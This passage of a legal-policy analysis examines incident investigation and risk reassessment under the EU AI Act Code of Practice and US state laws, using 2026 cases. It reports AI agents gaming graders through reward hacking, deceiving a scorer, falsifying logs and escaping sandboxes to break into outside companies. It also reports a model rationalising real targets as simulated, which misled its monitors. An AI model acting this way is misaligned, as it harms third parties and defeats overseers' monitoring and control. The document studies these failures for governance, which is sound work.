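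None of the three actions would do much about the model that OpenAI held chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI never put the model on the market, so the Commission has no supply to restrict. Article 93 also does not expressly let the Commission stop a company from testing a model on its own computers. The Commission could try to require a safer sandbox as a measure to reduce systemic risk, but it would first have to evaluate the model, and OpenAI could object that Article 2(8) puts an unreleased model outside the Act.

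## What must a root-cause analysis of a model incident show?

In November 2026, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic what had happened and what they had changed since. Under the Code of Practice, a signatory must also explain why a serious incident happened, by including a root-cause analysis in its final report. The Code describes that analysis in only one item of Measure 9.2.

### What Measure 9.2 requires

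In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code, Measure 9.2 requires the analysis to describe the model outputs that directly or indirectly led to the incident. It must also describe the factors that contributed to those outputs, including the inputs and "any failures or circumventions of systemic risk mitigations". Under the Code's glossary, "including" introduces a minimum, so a signatory must cover both and may have to look further.

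Measure 9.2 also requires the chain of events and a description of the material showing the model's involvement. In the invented case of the recipe app, the chain of events runs from a customer's question to the hospital, and the app's records show that the advice came from the model. The root-cause analysis starts with the finding that the model left out refrigeration warnings when an app asked for short answers, but this only describes the fault. A fuller analysis would explain why the model behaved this way, perhaps because its training rewarded brevity, and why no test before release caught it.

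The signatory must provide this information "to the best of their knowledge", so it must be honest and diligent but need not be certain. The detail must suit the severity of the incident, and Commitment 9 requires resources that match both the severity and the model's degree of involvement. A company that gave one engineer two days to investigate a death would fall short, even if the engineer reported everything he found.

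The Code doesn't define "root cause", prescribe a method for finding one or specify how far back the analysis must go. It also doesn't require an independent investigator or specify how sure a company must be before it calls something a cause. A useful report would give the evidence for each suspected cause, how confident the company is in it and which alternatives the company has ruled out.

It is also unclear whether the analysis must cover management failures, such as an employee dismissing an alert, but it probably must. The doubt arises because Measure 9.2 refers to factors behind the *generation* of outputs, which could be read to mean only training, prompts and filters. But a dismissed alert is a failed safeguard that lets the model go on producing harmful outputs. Under Measure 9.2, signatories are also to investigate the causes of the *incident*, so that they can improve their risk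 assessment.

Signatories may redact reports only as far as other EU law requires. Commercial sensitivity alone therefore doesn't seem to justify redaction, especially as Article 78 of the AI Act already obliges the AI Office to keep business secrets confidential.

### How an investigation proceeds

The inquiries into the 2026 incidents show what a root-cause analysis involves, whether or not the Act required them. OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face incident on 26 August. METR, which evaluates AI models, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day, having worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covered the Anthropic break-ins in July, and the company published a longer reassessment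 of them in September.

An investigator first preserves the evidence. For a model, that means the exact version, its settings and standing instructions, the tools it could use, and the transcripts of what it wrote and did. When OpenAI found on 5 July that agents had taken over an internal software repository, it took the repository offline and kept a copy of its storage.

The next step is to write a timeline. OpenAI's begins on 20 April, when agents first wrote a file to the repository, almost twelve weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. A good timeline also records what people knew and decided at each point, because readers learn little from a warning unless they can see who received it.

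The investigator then separates the immediate cause from the conditions that made it possible. At Hugging Face, the immediate cause was the agents' use of exposed credentials and software flaws to get in. OpenAI had also given them some tasks that nobody had solved, let them work for a very long time, and connected them all to the same repository. The investigator can apply the Commission's but-for test to each of these conditions.

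Providers can often test a suspected cause by experiment. Anthropic cut its transcripts off at chosen points, changed one piece of information and let the model continue many times. When it added clues that an attack was unauthorised, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead significantly less often. This supports the view that the original instructions contributed to the incident by not specifying which systems the model could attack. The method is limited because another model usually has to simulate the outside world's responses, and a model that misbehaved earlier in a transcript may keep misbehaving.

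Finally, the investigator checks whether the same cause exists elsewhere. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that matched. Anthropic found no further incidents of similar or worse severity.

### A chain of causes or a system of controls

The simplest analysis describes the incident as a chain of events. In the Hugging Face case, an agent receives an impossible task, looks for another way to score, finds a flaw in the repository, reaches the internet and breaks into a company that may hold useful information. An investigator who takes this approach will look for a step to block. OpenAI did this in early July. It rebuilt the repository, blocked the routes the agents had used and resumed the tests on 7 July. On 8 July, agents reached the internet again through a previously unknown flaw.

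A fault tree starts from the harm and works backwards, showing which conditions had to occur together. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* describes work by Mylius (2024), who had language models read incident reports and suggest causes for such trees. A tree would have shown OpenAI that the flaw was only one of several conditions, but it doesn't readily explain why people left those conditions in place.

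CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), a method developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, is designed to answer that question. It treats an accident as a failure of control. The investigator maps everyone and everything that was supposed to keep the system safe, from software filters to senior managers, then asks what each was responsible for, what information it had, and why people's decisions seemed reasonable at the time. The last step is to look for weaknesses that affect several of them, such as poor communication.

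Applied to the events in OpenAI's report, the method would raise questions like these:

| Part of the system | What happened | What CAST would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Agents earned rewards for results they got by unintended routes | Why did the graders accept those results? |
| Internal team, around 26 May | It saw an agent using an improvised message board and forbidden internet access | Whom was it supposed to tell? |
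| On-call staff, 27 June | They traced an alert to the test and advised that it could continue | What would have justified stopping it? |
| Incident responders, 5–7 July | They repaired the repository, and testing resumed | Who decided that the repair was enough? |

The published inquiries don't fully answer these questions. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board in early July, although an internal team had seen it in use weeks earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised the report as showing that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such signals, and METR's terms excluded the subject.

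CAST takes longer than tracing a chain of causes, has no natural stopping point, and can spread responsibility so widely that nobody has to change anything. For a fault with one clear origin, such as a coding error that affects a single filter, a chain is probably enough. The Code ties the level of detail to the severity of the incident, which supports a systems analysis where someone has died or where an earlier repair has failed, as one did at OpenAI. But the AI Office can't yet point to an established practice. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* describes incident analysis in AI safety as "nascent".

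### Why models are hard to investigate

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) say investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. They also recommend what developers and deployers should retain and hand over on request. The Code covers part of this. Under Measure 10.1, signatories must document a model's architecture, its safeguards and, as far as they know, how it fits into larger systems, and keep these documents for at least ten years after the model's release. The measure doesn't expressly mention tools, although the agents at OpenAI got out through one, the repository they installed software from.

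Logs are rarely complete. METR estimates that it saw just over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on the message board. Many transcripts had gaps, often because the agents' computing environments restarted. Agents also falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as small experiments, and METR could not rule out that some had altered records without leaving a trace. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had held administrator rights over the system that stored it.

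The model may be unavailable to investigators. After the incident, OpenAI encrypted the internal model that did most of the damage and restricted access to it. This was a sensible way to contain the model, but METR could not query or re-run it, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. A company could avoid this by letting a small team run the preserved version on isolated computers. If the model is on the market, the developer may have replaced the faulty version before anyone complains.

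Even when the right version of the model is available, it may behave differently when re-run. One of Anthropic's models stopped its attack when it identified its target as real. In July Anthropic treated this as an encouraging sign. In September Anthropic re-ran parts of the transcript, and the model continued the attack in most cases, so the original outcome may have been luck.

Comparing conditions requires many runs. Suppose a model takes a harmful step in 45 of 100 runs with the original instructions and in 40 of 100 with clearer ones. That difference could be due to chance, and the clearer instructions might reduce the rate by as much as 19 percentage points or increase it by as much as 9. A fall from 45 to 5 would be strong evidence that the clearer instructions helped.

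Another company often has the evidence. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events without knowing which model was behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI had the model's records but did not at first connect them with the break-in. The two companies made the connection on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files and Hugging Face recognised two of the credentials as stolen.

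A developer faces the same problem when its model causes harm through someone else's app. The app's maker has the user's conversation, the instructions it gave the model and any filters it added. The Code encourages agreements to share such information but gives the developer no right to it, so the developer should ask for that right in its contracts.

The reasoning a model writes before it acts may not reflect what led to the action, though investigators may be tempted to rely on it. Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded malicious software to a public registry, repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic took the outputs the model had received and showed them, one at a time, to separate copies of it. The copies judged 79% of these outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged such signs in about 1% of its steps.

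Anthropic then re-ran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the upload. Adding evidence that the target was real raised the share of runs in which the model said it was, or might be, real from about 11% to 88%. The model took the harmful course in about 45% of runs with or without the evidence. It stopped trying to upload the software by its original route only when a line of text stated outright that the system was on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated place to upload the software.

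An analysis that only quoted the model's reasoning would have named the wrong cause, or at best part of it. If the model's belief that it was in a simulation had been the main cause, stronger doubts about that belief should have made it more careful. The experiment doesn't show that the model was lying, because a model can admit that a target may be real and still think a simulation more likely. Anthropic also found no evidence that the model was aware of being dishonest.

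### Three inquiries compared

| | OpenAI | METR | Anthropic, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Its own systems, staff and training records | Data from OpenAI, nine researchers to question, six days on site | Its own transcripts, with help from the company that built the tests |
| Method | Reconstructing events and reviewing millions of model runs | Tracing messages back to agents, largely with AI analysts | AI-assisted search of 141,006 test runs |
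| Main finding | Impossible tasks, persistence and messages between agents, after training that had rewarded cheating | Agents worked together to deceive the automated scorer | Tests were connected to the internet by mistake |
| Main limit | The company investigated itself, with advisers it had hired | Excluded training, safeguards and OpenAI's response | Relied on what the models said they believed |

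Only OpenAI could examine how the behaviour had developed. It found that cheating had become more common during the training that produced the main model. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing it. The agent gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward for doing so.

OpenAI also has good evidence about the impossible tasks. No model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test (22%), yet those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. This doesn't quite prove that impossibility was the cause, because agents probably also worked longest on those tasks, and OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board.

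METR could not have made that comparison, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and METR received only about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from agents that had used the board. Those transcripts show how agents joined the attack, but not why most agents never did. METR's first set, of about 285 transcripts, was even narrower because OpenAI had selected it by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the problem, OpenAI supplied more data, and METR substantially revised its report.

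The two reports differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI writes that they were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online. METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. The agents could already produce the right answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. METR's account is more detailed and traces individual messages, so it is probably more accurate about the later stages of the attack. If it is right, hiding the solutions better would not have removed the agents' reason to attack.

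However, METR's account depends heavily on AI analysts that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. One analyst overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third summarised a plainly malicious act without making clear that it was malicious. METR checked what it could and says that people alone could not have done the work in the time available.

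OpenAI could also redact non-public information from METR's report. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private version had more than 100. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR also acknowledges that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of its drafting choices, though not its main conclusions.

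METR has called for more thorough investigation than it could do in its own inquiry. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, including how training and deployment gave rise to the agents' "motives". Independent researchers would do this work or at least review it. METR's agreement with Anthropic comes closer to this. It runs for an initial eight weeks, gives METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information.

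That agreement led to the discovery of a fourth incident before the inquiry had properly begun. Anthropic had started its July review on a Thursday and found the other three by the next day. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, it discovered a set that its search had missed. That set included the fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems.

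### Operational failure or misalignment?

In July Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model and connects it to tools. A model is misaligned if it acts in ways its developer doesn't want, even though the equipment around it works. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had given them access. It argued that the models had reasonably mistaken real companies for part of the exercise, though it criticised how far Mythos 5 had gone.

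By September Anthropic had changed its mind and also attributed the incidents to two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to suit what it is already doing, and recklessness in pursuit of a task. It regretted using the models' statements to make strong claims about what they believed.

Both explanations pass the but-for test. Anthropic still believes that nothing would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. Nothing serious would have happened, also, if the models had stopped at the first good evidence that their targets were real. Either can accurately be called the root cause, but the choice largely determines what the company does next.

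If the cause is operational, the company can leave the model as it is, but it has to check every network connection before a test, monitor the test as it runs, and set stricter requirements for the firms that build its tests. If the cause lies in the model, the company has to change its training, test for the same behaviour before each release, and examine its other models. Anthropic has since done some of both. Its new tests include a deliberately misconfigured exercise that can be solved only by going outside the stated limits. In a simulated version, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

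A company that had blamed only the network would also have had no reason to check whether a model's reasoning could mislead its monitors. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event. They caught the other incidents but missed the one with Mythos 5, because that model's reasoning that nothing was real misled them too.

A report under the Code should give the cause in the model at least as much weight as the network fault. The model's tendency to explain away evidence could affect anyone who uses it, whereas the network fault is confined to the laboratory, and many customers deliberately give their agents internet access. Anthropic's best counter-argument is that its commercial products have further protection. It found that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three original incidents, and that a separate check on autonomous actions would have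 blocked two. That is a reason to think the risk to customers is smaller, but it relies on the filters to prevent behavior that Anthropic had expected the model itself to avoid.

Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning. The behaviour did not increase during the training runs Anthropic examined, which suggests that training did not directly reward it. Adding more exercises in good conduct reduced the behaviour. A signatory could report that result under Measure 9.2 if it also described what it had tested and ruled out. But a company that knows that a remedy helps but not why the fault arose can't predict where else the fault will appear.

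## When must a developer reconsider whether a model's risk is acceptable?

A developer that can't find the root cause of an incident still has to decide whether to go on training and selling the model. Signatories of the Code of Practice may release a model only after finding its systemic risks acceptable. They must reconsider that finding if an incident undermines the reasons they gave for it, even if the harm was slight.

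### The original decision

Under Commitment 4, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code, a signatory sets criteria in its Framework and then applies them to the model. For each systemic risk, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. A tier for cyberattacks might begin where a model can find and exploit unknown security flaws without human help. Tiers may also take account of how a model tends to behave or how likely harm is.

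Signatories must use tiers for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. For other systemic risks, they may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

The Code doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. Each signatory must choose and justify a level, and may express its risk estimates in numbers or in words such as "moderate". If it uses only words, it will seldom be clear whether an incident has raised the estimate above that level.

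The signatory must also leave a safety margin between the risk it estimates and the risk it would accept. The margin must allow for the model becoming more capable after the assessment, tests having underestimated it, and safeguards failing. The Code lists the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as one of the uncertainties, so a company whose last estimate proved too low should use a wider margin for its next model.

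Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with a model's development, release or use only if it has found the risks acceptable. If they are not acceptable, or if it can foresee that they soon won't be, it must make them acceptable before proceeding. This means restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model as necessary, adding safeguards and repeating the assessment. Because the measure covers development, it can require a company to stop training a model that nobody outside the company uses.

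### What reopens the decision

In a Model Report, the signatory explains to the AI Office how it assessed the model's systemic risks and why it accepts them. It must also state in the report the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Under Measure 7.6, the signatory must update the report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the justification "has been materially undermined".

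This standard is easier to meet than showing that the risk has become unacceptable. Suppose a developer justified releasing a model by saying that its filters block nearly all requests for help with dangerous pathogens, and a researcher then publishes a simple way around the filters. The risk may still be acceptable, perhaps because the model knows little that is useful to an attacker. But the developer's justification relied on the filters, so it has to reassess the risk and write a new justification.

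Measure 7.6 gives five examples of grounds for an update:

- One of the conditions in the Model Report has materialised.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or access to tools have changed materially, or will.
- People use the model, or build it into products, in materially different ways.
- Serious incidents or near misses have occurred with the model or a similar one.
- The original tests no longer seem reliable, or much better tests have become available.

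The better reading is that all five examples illustrate the general test, so an incident that the developer predicted doesn't require an update if such incidents occur about as often as it predicted. Read literally, though, the fourth example makes every near miss a reason to update the report. The parallel rule on Frameworks, in Measure 1.3, covers only incidents and near misses that are "likely to indicate" that a model's risks are not acceptable, and one could argue that the drafters left those words out of Measure 7.6 on purpose. A developer that decides against updating after a serious incident should record its reasons, because Measure 10.1 requires it to keep track of key decisions and show them to the AI Office on request.

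A "similar model" is any general-purpose model, including a competitor's, that the signatory assumes, from the information it has, to be materially similar in capabilities, tendencies and access to tools. In a comparable case in July 2026, OpenAI's statement about the Hugging Face break-in prompted the review in which Anthropic found three incidents of its own, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). If OpenAI had kept quiet, Anthropic might have found them much later. The usefulness of the rule on similar models depends on what developers learn about each other's failures, and the Code doesn't require them to tell one another.

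For an update, Measure 1.2 requires the signatory to identify and analyse the systemic risks again and decide again whether they are acceptable, although it needn't repeat parts of the earlier assessment that are still sound. An incident can also affect other models, because the Code excuses a signatory from some duties, such as external testing, if a model is at least as safe as an earlier "safe reference model". If an incident gives reasonable grounds to doubt that the earlier model is a safe reference, the signatory has six months to find another one or do the work it had skipped.

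### How much time the developer has

The Code sets no fixed deadline for reassessing a model after an incident, but the signatory should finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the grounds for it. An appendix on testing gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, which is one indication of what is reasonable. A reassessment that needs new tests could therefore easily take more than a month.

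The signatory must give the AI Office access to the updated report within five business days of approving it. To speed up a release, the signatory may take up to 15 more business days, provided the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it sends an interim report with the justification. For its most capable models on the market, it must send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed.

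The duty to act under Measure 4.2 also applies once a developer can foresee that the risks will soon fail its criteria, so the developer can't always rely on its old decision until the new assessment is finished. If the first week of an investigation shows that the main safeguard doesn't work, for example, the developer can't go on selling the unchanged model for the rest of the month.

If a deliberate change to a model triggers the update, the signatory must finish the whole reassessment before it releases the change, which can delay an urgent repair. A new filter that only reduces risk hardly undermines the earlier justification, so the developer should be able to add it at once. Retraining may also change the model's behavior in other ways, so the reassessment should come first. The developer can limit access to the model while it assesses the retrained version.

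### Monitoring and the Framework

After release, the evidence for a reassessment should come mainly from post-market monitoring under Measure 3.5. Its stated purposes include finding out whether a risk might no longer be acceptable and whether the Model Report needs an update. A company that uses its model in its own products must monitor it there too.

Unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer, the signatory must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable released version, the version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, the model's written reasoning. The signatory may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and ordinarily may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Outside evaluators may find a fault that the developer would rather not look for.

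Monitoring under Measure 3.5 starts only when a model goes on the market. Before that, the signatory relies on quick tests at trigger points set in its Framework, for example after a certain amount of training. OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face break-in mainly to a model that was never on the market, so Measure 3.5 didn't apply.

Measure 1.3 requires signatories to review the Framework itself every 12 months, and sooner if they have reason to believe that it is inadequate or that they aren't following it. The review must list any departures from the Framework since the last review, with the reasons for them.

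### Three possible conclusions

After an incident, the developer may conclude that the harm was within the risk it had accepted, in which case it adds the incident to its data and continues monitoring. This conclusion is credible only if the developer estimated the risk before the incident, and did so precisely enough that the incident could have contradicted the estimate.

If the risk estimate was instead wrong, the developer updates the Model Report and applies the same criteria to the new estimate. Anthropic's break-ins are an example. In its September assessment, Anthropic writes that its auditing before release had not warned of misalignment this severe. That auditing had never included a cybersecurity exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the targets were real and had no solution within the permitted scope. Anthropic also says the incidents changed its view of how severe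 the consequences of these known faults could be.

The third possibility is that the criterion was wrong, so that a model could meet it and still be too dangerous. The developer then has to change its Framework and reassess every model it judged by the old criterion. OpenAI seems to have had this problem in 2026. Its risk policy, the Preparedness Framework, bases the highest cyber tier, "Critical", on what a model is able to do. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the first model it placed in that tier was Astra, which had no part in the Hugging Face break-in. The two models that broke in had therefore not been in the top tier. They were dangerous partly because they would leave the test environment, combined with how OpenAI was running them. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) called for an approach that "extends beyond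 the current Preparedness Framework".

### One escape in 450,000 tasks

In an invented example, a developer's Framework has two tiers for agents that can carry out cyberattacks unaided. An agent belongs in the lower tier if the developer is 95% confident that the agent leaves its permitted environment in fewer than one in 100,000 tasks. Otherwise it belongs in the higher tier, where the developer accepts the risk only if a person approves each of the agent's internet connections.

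Before release, the developer runs 400,000 realistic tasks without an escape. That puts the 95% upper limit on the true escape rate at about 3/400,000, or 0.75 per 100,000. The developer places the agent in the lower tier and releases it without the approval step.

In the first month, customers give the agent 50,000 tasks. During one task, the agent breaks into another company's server, and the developer stops it before it does any damage. After one failure in n trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 4.74/n.

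| | Before release | After the first month |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 400,000 | 450,000 |
| Escapes | 0 | 1 |
| Observed rate per 100,000 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 95% upper limit per 100,000 | 0.75 | 1.05 |
| Tier | Lower | Higher |

A single near miss has moved the agent into the higher tier. The developer must now update its Model Report and either introduce the approval step or stop offering the agent.

The developer justified the lower tier by its 95% confidence that the true escape rate was below one in 100,000. It no longer has that confidence, even though the observed rate is still far below that threshold. The escape isn't surprising, since a true rate of 0.75 per 100,000 would give a 31% chance of at least one escape in 50,000 tasks. Another 25,000 tasks without an escape would bring the upper limit back just below one in 100,000. The developer can run those tasks in a sealed test environment,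 or with the approval step in place, but it can't leave the agent as it is while it gathers the results.

The calculation also assumes that the tests resembled real use. If the root-cause analysis shows that the agent escaped through a tool missing from the tests, the 400,000 test tasks are little evidence of how likely such an escape is. If the developer counts only the customers' tasks, the upper limit is 9.5 per 100,000, and the original estimate was probably wrong.

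The criterion could also be wrong. Suppose customers' use of the agent grows to 10 million tasks a month. At one escape per 100,000 tasks, it would escape about 100 times a month. A per-task limit made sense for a small product, but it doesn't limit the total number of victims.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work after the summer's incidents, and both later restarted most of it.

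| What stopped | When it resumed | Main evidence the company published |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | After two weeks | Stronger isolation, attempts to break it, wider monitoring |
| OpenAI's largest planned training run | 28 August | New security requirements, tests of Astra's behaviour |
| OpenAI's frontier training and internal use, in September | 1 October | Break-out attempts by its own agents, followed by repairs |
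| Anthropic's external cyber evaluations | By 31 August | Automatic blocking of escapes, conditions for outside testers |

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. It held back the largest run for longer so that it could first gather evidence from smaller runs about the model's behaviour and the new safeguards.

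When OpenAI announced the restart of that run, it published two kinds of evidence. One was a test based on the Hugging Face incident, in which models were given very hard tasks and could try to break into the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to break in during 56% of tests, and Astra never did. How much a result of zero shows depends on the number of tests, since the true rate could still be almost 3% after 100 tests without an attempt. More importantly, OpenAI tested the current version of Astra, but the large run was to train future versions, and a model can learn to cheat during training, as OpenAI's own inquiry into the Hugging Face incident had found.

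The other evidence concerned safeguards, which matter more for a model whose behaviour may still change. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff are expected to pause an activity if the monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI later replayed the Hugging Face incident with the new monitoring. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face. This is good evidence for the monitoring, although OpenAI published it two months after the restart.

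About three weeks after that restart, an error in the network's address system let a research model in training reach the internet despite its isolation. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days.

During this second pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped and reached the internet, and OpenAI made repairs before restarting. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a company statement that it found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors detecting them. The statement doesn't rule out routes that are difficult, or that the monitors would detect. The testing is better evidence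 than OpenAI offered in August, because this time the company looked for ways its safeguards could fail and found some.

METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had since fixed everything affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

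Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review. Before resuming them, it introduced a classifier that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. It also reviewed recent internal tests and found no case of a model breaking out of Anthropic's own sandboxes, though models had exploited several set-up mistakes. Outside testers must now check before each evaluation that the environment is sealed, confirm that the task can be solved and tell the model what is off limits.

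These measures justified resuming the tests, because a properly sealed environment protects outsiders even if a model behaves badly. They don't show that the models are acceptable to sell. For that, Anthropic relies on the additional safeguards in its commercial products.

### Did the Code require the pauses?

Astra is the clearest case of a duty to slow down, although it involved no incident. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model was in the Critical tier. OpenAI's own policy required it to slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Signatories to the Code must carry out what their Frameworks contain. If OpenAI uses the Preparedness Framework as its Framework under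 the Code, ignoring that requirement would also have broken the Code.

The Code doesn't require a pause after every incident, so whether it required OpenAI's other two pauses depends on the company's risk acceptance decisions, which aren't public. But OpenAI would have had trouble arguing that the incidents didn't affect those decisions. Its agents had twice reached the internet from environments meant to keep them offline, and OpenAI says isolation is one of the three safeguards its approach relies on. Measure 4.2 probably required it to stop at least the affected work until it had restored that safeguard. This is a commitment under the Code, and the Act itself may not cover models that a company has never released.

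The Code did not require Anthropic to halt its external evaluations, and a long halt might have conflicted with the Code. Signatories must normally have independent experts test a model, and must give them access to the version with the fewest safeguards. Anthropic's models broke into other companies' systems under those conditions. A signatory that stops such tests for safety reasons stops collecting the evidence it needs to justify a release, so it has to make the tests safe instead.

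### What the companies have published

No revised Model Report on these incidents is publicly known. The lack of a public report isn't necessarily a breach, because the reports go to the AI Office. Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish a summary only if necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

Anthropic published a 186-page report in mid-August, apparently its August Risk Report. According to the summary in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in the report. That was before the company revealed a fourth break-in and conceded that the models' own misalignment had contributed to the incidents. Those findings seem enough to materially undermine an earlier justification, at least if it relied on the models' good behaviour. Anthropic has promised to say more in its next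 Risk Report, but has so far mentioned only cybersecurity.

In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI reports that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. This supports the release of Astra, but it also raises a question about Sol, which was already on sale. The finding that Sol attacked surrounding systems in 56% of the hardest tests is new evidence about its risk. OpenAI's justification for accepting that risk may still hold if it relied on production safeguards, but if OpenAI had assumed that Sol would respect the limits of its task, it needs to update Sol's Model Report.

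### Who checks the developer's judgement?

The developer sets the tiers, chooses the safety margin, estimates the risk and decides whether an incident has undermined its own reasoning. It also loses money while it isn't training or selling, so it has a strong incentive to conclude that an incident was within the risk it had already accepted. Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing for expected stock-market listings at the time, and that their different approaches to safety could affect when they released models.

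The developer has to state in advance, in its Model Report, what would make its justification for accepting the risk fail. The AI Office receives this report without redactions, unless national security law requires them, and can compare it with later incident reports. Suppose a developer wrote that its justification would fail if an agent reached the internet from a sealed environment. If an incident report then shows that one did, the developer can't plausibly claim that nothing has changed. The AI Office can also demand the records behind the decision, and evaluate the model if those records are insufficient. Euractiv reported that the European Commission was already assessing the companies' recent safety improvements in September.

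The Code adds some checks inside the company. A signatory can meet its duty to allocate responsibilities by, for example, assigning the monitoring of systemic risk to an executive who does not also run research or product development. That executive still works for the company but is not responsible for meeting a launch date.

For models on the market, the reply is fairly convincing if the conditions in the Model Report are specific. A developer that writes only that its justification would fail after "a significant change in risk" has not committed itself to anything, and the AI Office should ask for more specific conditions before an incident occurs.

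The reply is weaker for models in training. Measure 4.2 requires a developer to find the risks acceptable before it continues development, but the Model Report is due only when the model reaches the market. Reports on a company's existing models need only give a high-level outline of its plans for developing those models over the next six months, including new safeguards. OpenAI therefore didn't have to send the AI Office a Model Report on an unreleased model before restarting its training on 28 August or 1 October. The AI Office could have asked for the company's reasoning, but only if it knew about the decision.

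## What do California and New York require after an incident?

California and New York require developers of the most capable models to report certain incidents. Neither state's law expressly requires a developer to find out why an incident happened, correct the cause or reassess the risk. A developer has those duties only if it has written them into its published safety framework. Both laws cover far fewer incidents than the EU's duty on model providers.

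California's law, SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### Who has to report

Both laws apply to "frontier developers", meaning developers that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. That is ten times the EU's threshold for presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities. A "large" frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

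Every frontier developer must report incidents, but the penalties for not reporting apply only to large developers. If a start-up trains a frontier model before it has much revenue and then fails to report an incident, neither state can fine it under these laws.

Neither law exempts models that a developer has not released, and the reporting forms must include a question about whether the incident involved internal use of a model. This avoids the European dispute over whether the AI Act covers accidents during testing. However, a model counts as a frontier model only once its training has passed 10^26 operations.

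### Four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 calls a reportable event a "critical safety incident". The full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters), alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
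3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
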